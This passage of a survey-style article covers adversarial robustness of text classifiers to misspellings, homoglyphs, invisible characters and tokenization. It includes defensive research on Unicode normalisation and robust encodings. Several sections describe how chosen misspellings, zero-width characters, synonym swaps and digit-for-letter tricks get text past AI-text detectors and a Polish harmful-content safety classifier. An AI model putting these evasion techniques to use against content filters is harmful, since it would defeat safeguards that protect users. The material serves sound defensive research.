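| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Middle | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
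| Random | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Random, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on fully shuffled words also prepared the model for swaps and shuffled middles, but training on swaps did not prepare it for full shuffling. A word of eight different letters has 40,320 possible orders, and the training data can't have included more than a few of them for most words, so the model had apparently learned a rule. Each filter in its first layer multiplies the numbers for six neighbouring letters by learned weights and adds up the results. Belinkov and Bisk found that training on shuffled words made the weights within a filter nearly equal, so the sum depended little on the order of the letters.

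Sampled noise can therefore cover an enormous set of strings if a simple rule connects them. But ignoring letter order does not help a model guess which letter a mistyped one replaced, and the model trained on shuffled words scored lower on keyboard errors than the model trained on clean text. Sperduti and Moreo cite a similar result from a 2018 study by Heigold and colleagues, in which models still did much worse on kinds of error missing from their training.

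By this reasoning, homoglyphs might suit augmentation well, though Belinkov and Bisk did not test them. A model that reads letters and has learned that Cyrillic а can stand for Latin a could apply this in every word. A model that reads word pieces would have more to learn, because the same replacement produces different tokens in different words.

Natural errors were the hardest to prepare for. No model trained only on artificial noise scored above 18.7 on them in French. Training on natural errors raised the score to 36.0 but lowered the score on clean text by almost 14 points. Some of that gain may come from memorization, because the training and test errors came from the same list, which averaged fewer than three misspellings per word. Of about 40 German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined, 34 per cent followed the sound of the word, as in *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32 per cent left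 out a letter, which none of their artificial noise did.

### Choosing noise closer to real errors

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added the missing kinds of spelling error to the training data. Their program left 60 per cent of words unchanged and made one random character edit in each of the rest, split equally among deletions, insertions, replacements and swaps. It generated new errors in every pass over the data. They tested the models on natural errors from similar collections, which they had not used in training.

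Augmentation raised the German score from 12.5 to 23.3 on the text with the most natural errors, which recovered half of the points lost to them. It recovered about 28 per cent of the loss in French and 21 per cent in Czech. Scores on clean text rose or fell by less than one point. The benefit depended on the number of errors, and when only 2.4 per cent of the German words had one, the score rose by just 0.2 points.

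Deletions were the most important type of training noise. Leaving them out lowered the German score from 23.3 to 15.0, while leaving out swaps hardly changed it. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions shift the remaining letters, so the model learns to recognise letter sequences at unexpected distances from each other.

The same training had no clear effect on posts from Reddit. Many unusual spellings there are abbreviations, such as *catho* for the French *catholique*, which random single-letter edits would almost never produce. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) recovered part of the lost quality by imitating noise typical of social media. Developers can therefore gain more from augmentation if they know what their users type.

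### Training against the worst misspelling

Translation scores on random errors are averages, but Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton measured the worst case for a classifier in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019). They trained BERT, a transformer published in 2018, to label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. For each review, a program tried every way to swap, drop, add or mistype one letter inside a word, stopping if the label changed. It did not change the first or last letter of a word, words of fewer than four letters, or very common words.

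One chosen edit lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The edits hardly affected people. In a check of 50 reviews that BERT had mislabelled after an edit, 48 kept the same sentiment.

Pruthi and colleagues tried both kinds of training. For random augmentation, they added one randomly misspelt copy for each example. For adversarial training, they searched for misspellings that fooled the current classifier, trained on a selection of them, and repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. The table also includes a spelling checker and three versions of their own defence, a word recogniser:

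| Defence | No edit | One chosen edit | Two chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spelling checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words left as typed | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words replaced with *a* | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

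The figures for two edits are upper limits, because the program kept the most harmful first edit and then searched for a second instead of trying every pair.

Random augmentation lowered worst-case accuracy, and adversarial training raised it by barely one point. Both versions of BERT learned to label the altered training examples correctly but did not generalize to misspellings of other words. Random augmentation might still have lowered the average error on accidental misspellings, but Pruthi and colleagues did not measure this.

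Adversarial training also takes far more computation than random augmentation, which needs no search. A seven-letter word allows roughly 190 of these edits, most of them insertions. A review with eight such words has about 1,500 versions with one edit, so finding one that changes the label can take up to 1,500 runs of the classifier. Trying every pair of edits in different words would take about a million runs.

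### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

The word recogniser is a separate network that reads a possibly misspelt sentence and predicts the correct word at each position. It passes these words to the classifier, which needs no retraining. Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser on film reviews with random misspellings, so it also relies on augmentation. They credit the recogniser's success to its more direct training, since it gets the correct answer for every word, while a sentiment classifier gets only one label for a whole review.

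The recogniser receives a word's first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between. *Beautiful* and *beuatiful* are therefore the same input, and swapping interior letters has no effect. When unknown words were replaced by *a*, BERT was 88.3 per cent accurate both on unaltered reviews and on reviews with a chosen swap.

The main recogniser covers 10,000 words, so it needs a fallback for the rest. It can leave an unrecognised word as typed, pass it to a second recogniser trained on a larger collection of reviews with about 78,000 words, or replace it with a neutral word such as *a*. The second recogniser was the most accurate, with errors in 6.9 per cent of words compared with 10.6 per cent for the neutral word, but the neutral word protected BERT best.

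Pruthi and colleagues explain this by counting how many different inputs a sender can produce. If $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ are the altered versions of a sentence $s$, $W$ is the recogniser, and $V$ turns its output into the classifier's input, they define *sensitivity* as

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of different values among } V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right]$$

For classifiers that read letters or word pieces, sensitivity was 30.3 per cent when the recogniser left unknown words as typed, 14.7 per cent with the second recogniser and 11.3 per cent with the neutral word. If a sentence has 200 altered versions, the sender can give the classifier about 61 different inputs when unknown words are left as typed and about 23 with the neutral word. If each input had an independent 3 per cent chance of changing the label, the chance of at least one success would be 84 per cent with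 61 inputs and 50 per cent with 23.

The same effect appeared without a recogniser. An older network that reads whole words and replaces every unknown word with one placeholder started with an accuracy of only 79.2 per cent, but under one chosen edit it kept 58.6 per cent and was more accurate than BERT. A similar network that reads single letters fell from 70.3 to 32.6 per cent. Treating all unknown words alike loses information, but it also gives a sender fewer ways to change the classifier's output.

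A recogniser that restores more words may well be better against accidental errors. Substituting the neutral word can also remove words that matter. On a test of whether two sentences have the same meaning, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0 to 84.0 per cent because the recogniser replaced correctly spelt names.

### Varying the tokens instead of the letters

Developers can also keep the spelling unchanged and vary how the tokenizer splits it, which is called *subword regularisation*. Kudo introduced it in 2018 with a tokenizer that assigns probabilities to different splits. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) describes a simpler method that works with ordinary byte-pair encoding. At each step, the tokenizer lists the merges it could apply, drops each one with a probability of usually 10 per cent, and applies the earliest-learned merge that remains, stopping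 when none remain. After training, it applies merges without dropping any.

With the six merges from the *doctor* example, this method leaves the word whole about 72 per cent of the time and splits it into *doct* and *or* about 8 per cent of the time. The model is therefore trained on *doct*, the first token of the misspelling *doctro*, as the beginning of *doctor*. The method also gives leftover tokens some training.

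In twelve translation tests, BPE-dropout raised scores on clean text by 0.5 to 2.4 points over ordinary byte-pair encoding. Most of the larger gains were on small datasets. On misspelt text, it raised scores by up to about 2 points, even with plenty of training data. It also made the training sequences about 1.25 times as long.

More recent work has tested larger models on correctly spelt text split into tokens in unusual ways. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that random splits lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8 per cent. After fine-tuning on randomly split text, the model's accuracy on puzzles about letters and words stayed almost constant however finely they split the text. *StochasTok* (2025), which introduced one of their methods, found that such training brings a model's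 internal vectors for different splits of the same word closer together.

How the program samples the cuts matters when someone searches for the worst one. The *StochasTok* method favours some cuts and never produces others, so a sender can look for the ones missing from training. Steger and colleagues found that the method protected well against random cuts, but clearly less well against chosen cuts than methods that sample evenly.

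Koutsiaris (2026), in *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share*, trained each model on text cut with three token lists, of 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. The smaller lists use only the earliest merges, so they cut text into smaller pieces. Typing errors lowered the models' scores by 12.5 to 15.4 points less with the smallest list than with the full one.

Those figures compare two ways of running the same model, so smaller pieces may account for much of the difference. Compared with models trained and run on a single list, the advantage was 4.2 points with a list of 8,192 tokens and 3.8 with 32,768. Koutsiaris suggests that a typing error resembles a new way of splitting a word, which these models were trained to handle.

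With this protection, the larger model predicted clean text 3.64 per cent worse, in bits per byte, than a model trained only on the full list. In a direct comparison, predictions were 3.44 per cent worse with several lists and 1.40 per cent worse with BPE-dropout, but Koutsiaris gives no typing-error result for BPE-dropout. The models were tiny, with about 3 and 11 million parameters excluding embeddings, and they predicted text instead of labels.

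### Augmentation in current language models

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, tested augmentation on two Qwen models as classifiers. They trained each model on requests and answers, either with clean requests or with random characters in some of them. The models then labelled news by topic and sentences by sentiment, while the researchers replaced a growing share of the characters. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent without and with augmentation:

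| Model and task | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, topic | 67 → 68 | 68 → 65 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sentiment | 90 → 87 | 85 → 83 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, topic | 76 → 72 | 78 → 73 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, sentiment | 91 → 91 | 88 → 89 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

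Augmentation helped in all four cases when 30 per cent of the characters were random. At that rate, only about 12 per cent of six-letter words are intact, far fewer than in almost anything people type by accident. At 5 per cent, the level closest to ordinary typing, accuracy fell in three of the four cases. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 3 points in one case and 4 in another, although Tao and colleagues describe it as preserved. Accuracy sometimes rose by 2 points when they added noise, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

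The stage at which noisy text was added to training also mattered. Tao and colleagues tried to make finished models more robust with a short extra round of training on noisy text, but accuracy on other tasks fell to nearly zero. Smaller training steps avoided this drop but gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy sentiment sentences and did not improve models that were already fairly robust.

Altered examples can also be put in the prompt, without retraining the model. Steger and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved word puzzles before each question. When the question was split into pieces at random, the model answered 72.3 per cent correctly if the examples were split normally and up to 80.7 per cent if they were also split at random. The gains on six other tests were smaller. All the text was spelt correctly, so the benefit for misspelt text is unknown.

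Developers also have to repeat augmentation over time. Sperduti and Moreo point out that spelling habits change, so a noise model that matches today's misspellings gradually becomes outdated. They add that augmentation usually makes some kinds of misspelling more common in the training data than in real text.

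## Rewriting look-alike text to a standard form

Normalisation replaces unusual strings with ones already covered by the model's training data, so the model does not need retraining on altered text to handle them. A program rewrites the text in fixed steps before it reaches the tokenizer. Each step reverses one kind of alteration, but most can also damage correct text.

A restaurant review appears on the screen as "awful café, 𝕓𝕒𝕕 fооd, slow serivce". The word *awful* contains a zero-width space (U+200B), and the é in *café* is a plain e followed by a separate accent (U+0301). The letters of *bad* are double-struck, *food* has two Cyrillic о's (U+043E), and *service* has two swapped letters. In the table, braces mark the code points that a reader could not see or tell apart.

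| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| As typed | aw{200B}ful cafe{0301}, 𝕓𝕒𝕕 f{043E}{043E}d, slow serivce |
| Delete invisible format characters | awful cafe{0301}, 𝕓𝕒𝕕 f{043E}{043E}d, slow serivce |
| NFC | awful café, 𝕓𝕒𝕕 f{043E}{043E}d, slow serivce |
| NFKC | awful café, bad f{043E}{043E}d, slow serivce |
| Replace look-alikes from a table | awful café, bad food, slow serivce |
| Correct the spelling | awful café, bad food, slow service |

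### Deleting invisible characters

Unicode's *format* category includes zero-width spaces and joiners, marks that set text direction, and the soft hyphen. Deleting every character in this category repairs *awful*. This step should come first, because an invisible character between an e and its accent would prevent NFC from joining them.

The rule misses variation selectors, which belong to a different category. It also fails to undo two of the alterations Boucher and colleagues used. Deleting the control characters that reorder the display leaves the letters in the wrong order, and deleting a backspace leaves the extra letter it hid. In both cases, a program would have to work out what the screen shows.

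Invisible characters are part of correct spelling in some languages. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) cites a Persian word that means "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for eyewitness is misspelt without the same character, and deleting a joiner from the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka makes its first part look wrong. The document therefore describes where names should be allowed to contain joiners, such as between two letters that would otherwise connect in a cursive script. A cleaning program could apply the same test, keeping the character in Persian and deleting it from an English word.

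### NFC and NFKC

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. *Canonically equivalent* sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look the same, such as é stored as one code point or as a letter plus an accent. *Compatibility equivalence* is weaker, and equivalent forms can differ in appearance or behaviour. It links 𝕓 with b, a circled 1 with 1, and the single character ﬁ with the two letters f and i.

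NFC removes canonical differences by splitting every composite character into its parts, sorting the accents into a fixed order, and rejoining the parts where Unicode has a composite character for them. Canonically equivalent strings then have identical code points, so the tokenizer produces the same tokens. This is safe for ordinary text because the Unicode Consortium tells programmers to always treat such strings as equal.

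NFKC works the same way but also splits characters according to compatibility equivalence, so a separate NFC step is unnecessary. It turns 𝕓𝕒𝕕 into *bad*, and it protected XGLM from most styled letters in the comparison of fourteen tokenizers. It leaves the Cyrillic letters in *food* unchanged because Latin o and Cyrillic о are different abstract characters.

The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". For instance, NFKC changes 2⁵ to 25 and makes differently styled mathematical letters identical. The Consortium compares it to converting text to lower case, which helps in finding the core of a word but is sometimes the wrong change. NFKC would do little harm to a film-review classifier, but it might remove evidence useful for sorting mathematical papers by subject.

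### The confusables table and its skeletons

Repairing *food* requires a table of characters that look alike. The Consortium publishes one, confusables.txt, with Unicode Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*. The standard is about identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, where one name must not pass for another. The table covers about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

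A program compares two names by converting each into a *skeleton*. It splits composite characters into their parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its group's representative from the table, and splits any new composites. If the skeletons match, the names are confusable. The names *food* and *fооd* have the same skeleton, so a website could refuse the second as a user name when the first is taken.

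A skeleton is often unsuitable as input for a classifier. The table replaces *m* with *rn* because the two look similar, so *modem* and *modern* both become *rnodern*. This helps find names that people might confuse, but a classifier would receive a strange string in place of two common words. The documentation of *Unicode::Security*, a software library on MetaCPAN that implements the standard, says that skeletons are not for display, storage or transmission and compares them to hash codes, which programs use only to look things up.

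Text-cleaning programs therefore usually use only part of the table, such as the entries that replace a foreign letter with a plain Latin one. The order of the steps still matters, because the table and NFKC convert 31 characters differently, by paultendo's count. One is the long s (ſ) of old printed books. NFKC turns it into s, while the table turns it into f because the two look alike. If the table is applied first, *ſad* becomes *fad* instead of *sad*.

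Even a small table of look-alikes can damage text in other scripts. The Russian word *рост* (growth) begins with three letters that look like Latin p, o and c. Replacing them leaves a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic that is far rarer in training data than the original word. A program can avoid this by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, but it will then miss an English word spelt entirely with Cyrillic letters.

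### Spelling correction

After these steps, only *serivce* is still wrong. A corrector lists the known words one or two edits away, multiplies each word's frequency by the probability of the typing error, and chooses the word with the highest product. *Service* is common and only one swap away, so the corrector will very probably choose it.

Correcting the spelling before replacing look-alike letters would be riskier. If both *o*'s in *food* were still Cyrillic, a spelling corrector would treat them as wrong letters. *Food*, *find*, *feed* and *fund* would all be two replacements away, and the corrector might choose the most frequent of them. Replacing the look-alikes first removes this ambiguity.

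A spelling corrector misses errors that produce another correct word, such as *weak* for *week*, unless it considers the rest of the sentence. It can also change a correctly spelt name into a common word. A wrong guess gives the classifier an ordinary word that the writer did not mean, instead of leaving the unusual spelling in place. A sender who can test many misspellings can look for one that the corrector changes into a harmless word.

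### One code for a word and its misspellings

*Robust encodings* (RobEn), a method from 2020, assigns the same code to words that people could confuse after a typing error, and gives the classifier only the codes. The method does not need to guess which word the writer meant. Its main purpose is to make it possible to measure robust accuracy exactly, even when a sender may misspell every word in a text.

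The method starts with a precise rule for the allowed misspellings. In each word, the sender may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbours, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Let $B(w)$ be the set of spellings that this allows for the word $w$, including the original. For a text $x$ with words $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the allowed versions are all combinations of the allowed spellings:

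$$B(x) = \{(\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_L) : \tilde{x}_i \in B(x_i) \text{ for every } i\}$$

For "the movie was miserable", the rule allows 78 spellings of *the*, 182 of *movie*, 78 of *was* and 390 of *miserable*, so the four-word sentence has 431,842,320 versions. The average film review in the test data has about $10^{97}$ versions. The same review has about five million under the rule that Pruthi and colleagues used, which allows at most two misspelt words.

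No computer could run a classifier on $10^{97}$ versions of a review. Instead, researchers usually search for misspellings that cause errors, which gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

RobEn makes an exact check possible by reducing the number of different inputs that can reach the classifier. Let $\pi$ be the function that assigns a code to each word, $\alpha(x)$ the sequence of codes for the text, and $g$ the classifier that receives it. Two misspelt versions with the same codes must get the same label, so it is enough to test each code sequence once:

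$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\left[g(\alpha(\tilde{x})) = y\right] = \min_{z \in \alpha(B(x))} \mathbf{1}\left[g(z) = y\right]$$

The number of possible code sequences for a review is the product of the number of codes each word's misspellings can receive. If eight words in a ten-word review have one possible code each and the other two have two each, there are four sequences. Running the classifier on each one gives the exact worst case for the review, however many misspellings the rule allows.

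### Choosing which words share a code

An extreme version would give every word the same code. No misspelling could then change the label, but the classifier could not distinguish any texts. RobEn balances resistance to misspellings, called *stability*, with the ability to tell texts apart, called *fidelity*.

They began with 100,000 common English words. Each misspelling that is not itself on the list gets the code of the most frequent word that could have produced it. If $\rho(w)$ is the relative frequency of a word and $B_\pi(w)$ is the set of codes that its allowed spellings can receive, the stability of a set of clusters $C$ is

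$$\text{Stab}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

The score is highest when every word's misspellings all have the same code. To measure fidelity, the method gives each word its own vector $v_i$, with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere. It represents a cluster by the average $\mu_{c(i)}$ of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency:

$$\text{Fid}(C) = -\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i - \mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

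Merging two common words costs a lot of fidelity. Merging a rare word with a common one costs little, because the classifier can treat the code almost as if it stood for the common word alone. The combined score is

$$\Phi(C) = \gamma\,\text{Fid}(C) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C)$$

with $\gamma = 0.3$ in the main experiments. The developers chose this value because it gave the highest robust accuracy on a set of film reviews reserved for such choices.

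The words *at*, *abet* and *about*, from the developers' illustration, show how stability is calculated. *At* and *abet* can both become *aet*, and *abet* and *about* can both become *abot*, but no allowed misspelling connects *at* with *about*. Suppose these are the only words, with invented frequencies of 0.6 for *at*, 0.3 for *about* and 0.1 for *abet*. If each word has its own code, misspelling *abet* can produce any of the three codes. Misspelling *at* or *about* never changes its code, because both words are more frequent than *abet*. Stability is therefore $-(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 \times 3) = -1.2$.

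| Words that share a code | Stability | Fidelity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.20 | 0 | −0.840 |
| *abet* and *about* | −1.10 | −0.15 | −0.815 |
| *abet* and *at* | −1.10 | −0.17 | −0.821 |
| *at* and *about* | −1.10 | −0.40 | −0.890 |
| all three | −1.00 | −0.54 | −0.862 |

The method starts with a separate code for each word and repeatedly makes the merge that raises the combined score most. Here it merges *abet* with *about* and stops, because adding *at* would lower the score. A sender can still change the code of *abet* by typing *aet*, but the classifier can distinguish *about* from *at*.

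A simpler version ignores fidelity and merges every chain of words linked by shared misspellings, so all three words end up together. This makes all misspellings harmless, but it also treats *at* and *about* as the same word even though they share no misspellings.

### How well the codes worked

The developers used the codes with BERT on six tasks, including judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT had learned ordinary words in pretraining, so they represented each cluster by its most frequent word. In the toy example, BERT would receive *about* whenever someone wrote *abet*.

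With the balanced clusters, average robust accuracy was 71.3 per cent. The simpler version was 1.3 points less accurate on that measure and 2.8 points less accurate on correctly spelt text. When the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues corrected the text first, BERT was 78.2 per cent accurate on correctly spelt text but only 35.3 per cent accurate when a search chose the misspellings. Against such a search, BERT did even worse without a defence, or when trained with four randomly misspelt copies of each example.

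The comparison understates RobEn's advantage. Its 71.3 per cent is its exact worst-case accuracy, except that the developers counted the 0.009 per cent of examples with more than 10,000 possible code sequences as failures. The recogniser's 35.3 per cent is an upper limit from a short search, so its true robust accuracy is probably lower.

The guarantee covers only the misspellings in $B(x)$, which excludes *Fооd* with two Cyrillic letters and any word with a changed first letter. If such a string is neither on the word list nor an allowed misspelling of a listed word, it receives the code shared by unknown words, and the classifier loses the evidence it contained. Replacing look-alikes before assigning codes would fix the Cyrillic case. The method encodes each word separately, so it cannot use the rest of the sentence to decide which word in a cluster the writer meant.

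### A short table or a long one

Recent tests of cleaning mostly involve detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a document. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine of them. Most earlier studies altered only the machine-written documents and compared them with unaltered human ones. Shill and Nandi altered both, since people's writing can also pick up invisible characters and other changes. They set each detector to flag about 1 per cent of unaltered human documents as machine-written.

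After the researchers inserted invisible zero-width characters, one detector flagged 98 per cent of the human documents as machine-written. This probably happened because the detector flags text whose tokens a language model finds easy to predict, and a character repeated throughout a text is very predictable. The detector had seemed to improve under the usual test, which alters only machine-written text. The probability that it ranked a machine-written text above a human one rose from 0.75 to almost 1.00 in that test, but fell to 0.58 when the researchers altered both kinds of text.

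Cleaning the text almost completely reversed this effect. Shill and Nandi deleted the zero-width characters, replaced look-alikes using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC normalization. In the zero-width test, 97 per cent of the cleaned documents were byte-for-byte identical to the originals, and the detector's false-positive rate returned to 1 per cent. In the homoglyph test, the nine detectors caught 86 to 104 per cent as many machine-written texts after cleaning as they did when the texts were unaltered.

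They then tried the Consortium's full 1,861-entry list of characters that resemble the basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. Their figures show a recovery of 80 to 105 per cent, although they write that the list "does not recover detection". Four detectors caught fewer machine-written texts than with the short table, and the other five caught as many or slightly more.

The long list did more harm to unaltered text than the short table. It changed 15.3 per cent of the original documents in the main collection, compared with 2.8 per cent for the short table, and raised false accusations for four of the nine detectors, while the short table raised them for none. However, the run with the long list also seems to have merged repeated spaces, since it repaired text with extra spaces almost completely. When Shill and Nandi added that step to the short table, false accusations rose for one detector,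 so the fairer comparison is four detectors against one.

Shill and Nandi blame entries that turn different characters into the same letter, such as one that changes a look-alike of capital I into a small l. These entries are acceptable for making a skeleton, which nobody reads as text, but they produce misspellings in a document.

The short table also had an advantage in the main test because its entries cover the characters that the alteration program used. It reversed 99.3 per cent of the replaced characters in that collection but only 61.8 per cent in a second one, where the long list reversed 98.0 per cent. The short table lacks the Cyrillic capital І, so even in the first collection only 31 per cent of the documents with homoglyphs became identical to the originals. Shill and Nandi recommend choosing a table to match the alterations the operator expects. A short table will need regular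 additions if the sender can try other characters.

They also tested replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms, which reduced the share of machine-written texts that one leading detector caught from 74 to 30 per cent. No normalisation table could reverse this change, because the altered text already consists of ordinary characters and correctly spelt words.

### Cleaning the training data or the incoming text

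A developer can clean the training text, the text the finished classifier receives, or both. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) compared all the combinations in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, for a detector trained on about 1.5 million texts. Their cleaning program replaces look-alikes, simplifies punctuation, removes accents and invisible characters, and merges repeated spaces. Part of the training data came from RAID, which has eleven altered versions of each text and was also the main collection in Shill and Nandi's study.

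They tested the detectors on 672,000 texts from a part of RAID whose labels are secret. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones:

| Training text | Incoming text | All test texts | Unaltered texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| cleaned | cleaned | 94.5 | 95.4 |
| cleaned | as received | 79.5 | 95.3 |
| as collected | as received | 93.8 | 97.2 |
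| as collected | cleaned | 96.6 | 97.0 |

Cleaning only the training text gave by far the worst result. RAID's versions with homoglyphs, invisible characters and extra spaces had served as a kind of data augmentation. Cleaning turned them back into copies of the originals, and the developers removed the duplicates, leaving 1,223 of 1,892 texts in one sample. The detector was therefore trained without examples of these alterations, but the incoming text could still contain them.

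The losses came almost entirely from texts with homoglyphs and texts with zero-width spaces, two of the twelve kinds of text in RAID, including the unaltered originals. Mady and colleagues report that cleaning only the training data lowered the detection rate from 85.8 to 11.1 per cent for texts with homoglyphs and from 73.8 to 1.1 per cent for texts with zero-width spaces. Cleaning the incoming text as well raised both rates to 97.0 per cent, the same as for unaltered text.

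For these two alterations, cleaning the incoming text worked better than training on altered text, because the program could recover nearly all of the original text. Cleaning also helped an existing detector that used a different tokenizer and had not been trained on the task.

Leaving the training text alone is less certain to help if the incoming text is cleaned. The difference is about 2 points in the table, and about 7 in a second version of the detector that also received measurements of writing style. Mady and colleagues trained each combination only once, and three runs of a single combination differed by up to 10.7 points. The cleaned training set was also smaller, which could explain part of the difference.

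In this test, cleaning incoming text lowered detection by at most about a quarter of a point for the kinds of text it did not help. All the texts were in English, however, so this small loss is no evidence that the program is safe for other languages. The same program would turn the Polish word *sąd* (court) into *sad* (orchard) and delete the non-joiner that distinguishes the two Persian phrases.

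### Cleaning text for a Polish safety classifier

In *Baszta*, a company report, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a cleaning program for Polish that keeps accents. It prepares text for a classifier with five labels, including hate, crime and self-harm. The program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes gaps between the letters of a word, shortens repeated letters, and changes digits back into the letters they stand for. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and actual numbers unchanged.

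Górski and colleagues altered 520 prompts in six ways and counted how often the classifier's decision on a label differed from its decision on the original prompt:

| Alteration | Decisions changed without cleaning (%) | With cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Digits for letters | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| Spaces between letters | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Repeated letters | 14.6 | 3.0 |
| Accents removed | 2.6 | 2.6 |
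| Several alterations together | 12.4 | 7.8 |
| Average | 8.7 | 3.0 |

The program had the least effect on combined alterations, apart from missing accents, which it does not try to restore. Each of its rules matches a particular pattern, which a second alteration may hide. For instance, if a sender replaces letters with digits and puts spaces between the characters, the program has to detect that the digits belong to a word before it can change them back.

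Górski and colleagues point out that they wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them. The classifier had also been trained on three of the alterations. The test shows that the rules work as intended, but a sender looking for gaps in them could do much more damage than the 3.0 per cent average suggests.

Almost all of the prompts were harmful, so they are also of little use for measuring false alarms. An operator would need to know how often the program changes a harmless message into one that the classifier flags. Measuring this requires a test on ordinary messages that contain real product codes, foreign names and deliberate spacing.

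## Representing text by its appearance

A look-alike table covers only the characters someone has entered. A model could instead compute a character's vector from its drawn shape. A character absent from the training data would then get a vector close to those of the familiar characters it resembles.

The simplest method draws the character on a small grid and uses the darkness of each square as one number in the vector, such as 1 for a filled square and 0 for an empty one. If e fills 40 squares and é fills the same 40 plus six for the accent, the cosine similarity of their vectors is $40/\sqrt{40 \times 46} \approx 0.93$. Latin a and Cyrillic а look identical in most fonts, so their similarity is 1.

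### How people and models read altered letters

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, tested whether ordinary training teaches a model which characters look alike. They used ELMo, a language model that builds each word's vector from learned embeddings of its characters. Their version had embeddings for the first 30,000 Unicode characters and was trained on a billion words of text.

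Apart from a few common cases, such as e and é, a character's nearest neighbours in the trained model looked nothing like it. Most of the neighbours of e, i and A were Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. Eger and colleagues believe that the neighbours were largely random, and that these scripts dominated because they supply so many of the 30,000 characters. This explanation is consistent with the fact that training barely adjusts the embeddings of rare tokens.

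The researchers then wrote a program, VIPER, that replaces each character of a text with a chosen probability. It can take the replacements from three sources:

- **Pictures:** the characters with the most similar images on a grid of 24 × 24 squares, which gives vectors of 576 numbers
- **Names:** characters whose Unicode names mention the same letter in the same case, some of which look quite different, such as Cyrillic и for i
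- **Easy accents:** one hand-picked form of each letter with a mark above or below it, such as ĉ for c

Six people with native or near-native English tried to restore the original sentences. Even when VIPER altered 80 per cent of the characters, they restored at least 93 per cent of the text's characters on average, whichever source the replacements came from. Easy accents made almost no difference. They copied 75 per cent of the accented sentences perfectly and 72.5 per cent of the unaltered ones, in which they also made typing mistakes.

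Software did much worse on the name-based replacements. A model that converts spelling into pronunciation lost 40 per cent of its performance when a tenth of the characters changed. Three programs that label words by part of speech all fell below 60 per cent of their normal score when 40 per cent of the characters changed. Performance fell even more on finding the phrases in a sentence, and the largest loss in any test was 82 per cent.

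Toxic-comment classifiers lost the least, about 30 per cent of their score with nine in ten characters altered. But the measure makes this loss look small. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so a classifier reduced to guessing would still score 0.5, a loss of only about half.

The models did almost as badly with easy accents as with name-based replacements, although people found the accents much easier. An altered text's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for models.

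Eger and colleagues measured each comment's toxicity level by adding up the classifier's probabilities for six labels, such as insult and threat. Altering a tenth of the characters lowered this level for about a quarter of toxic comments but rarely raised it for harmless ones.

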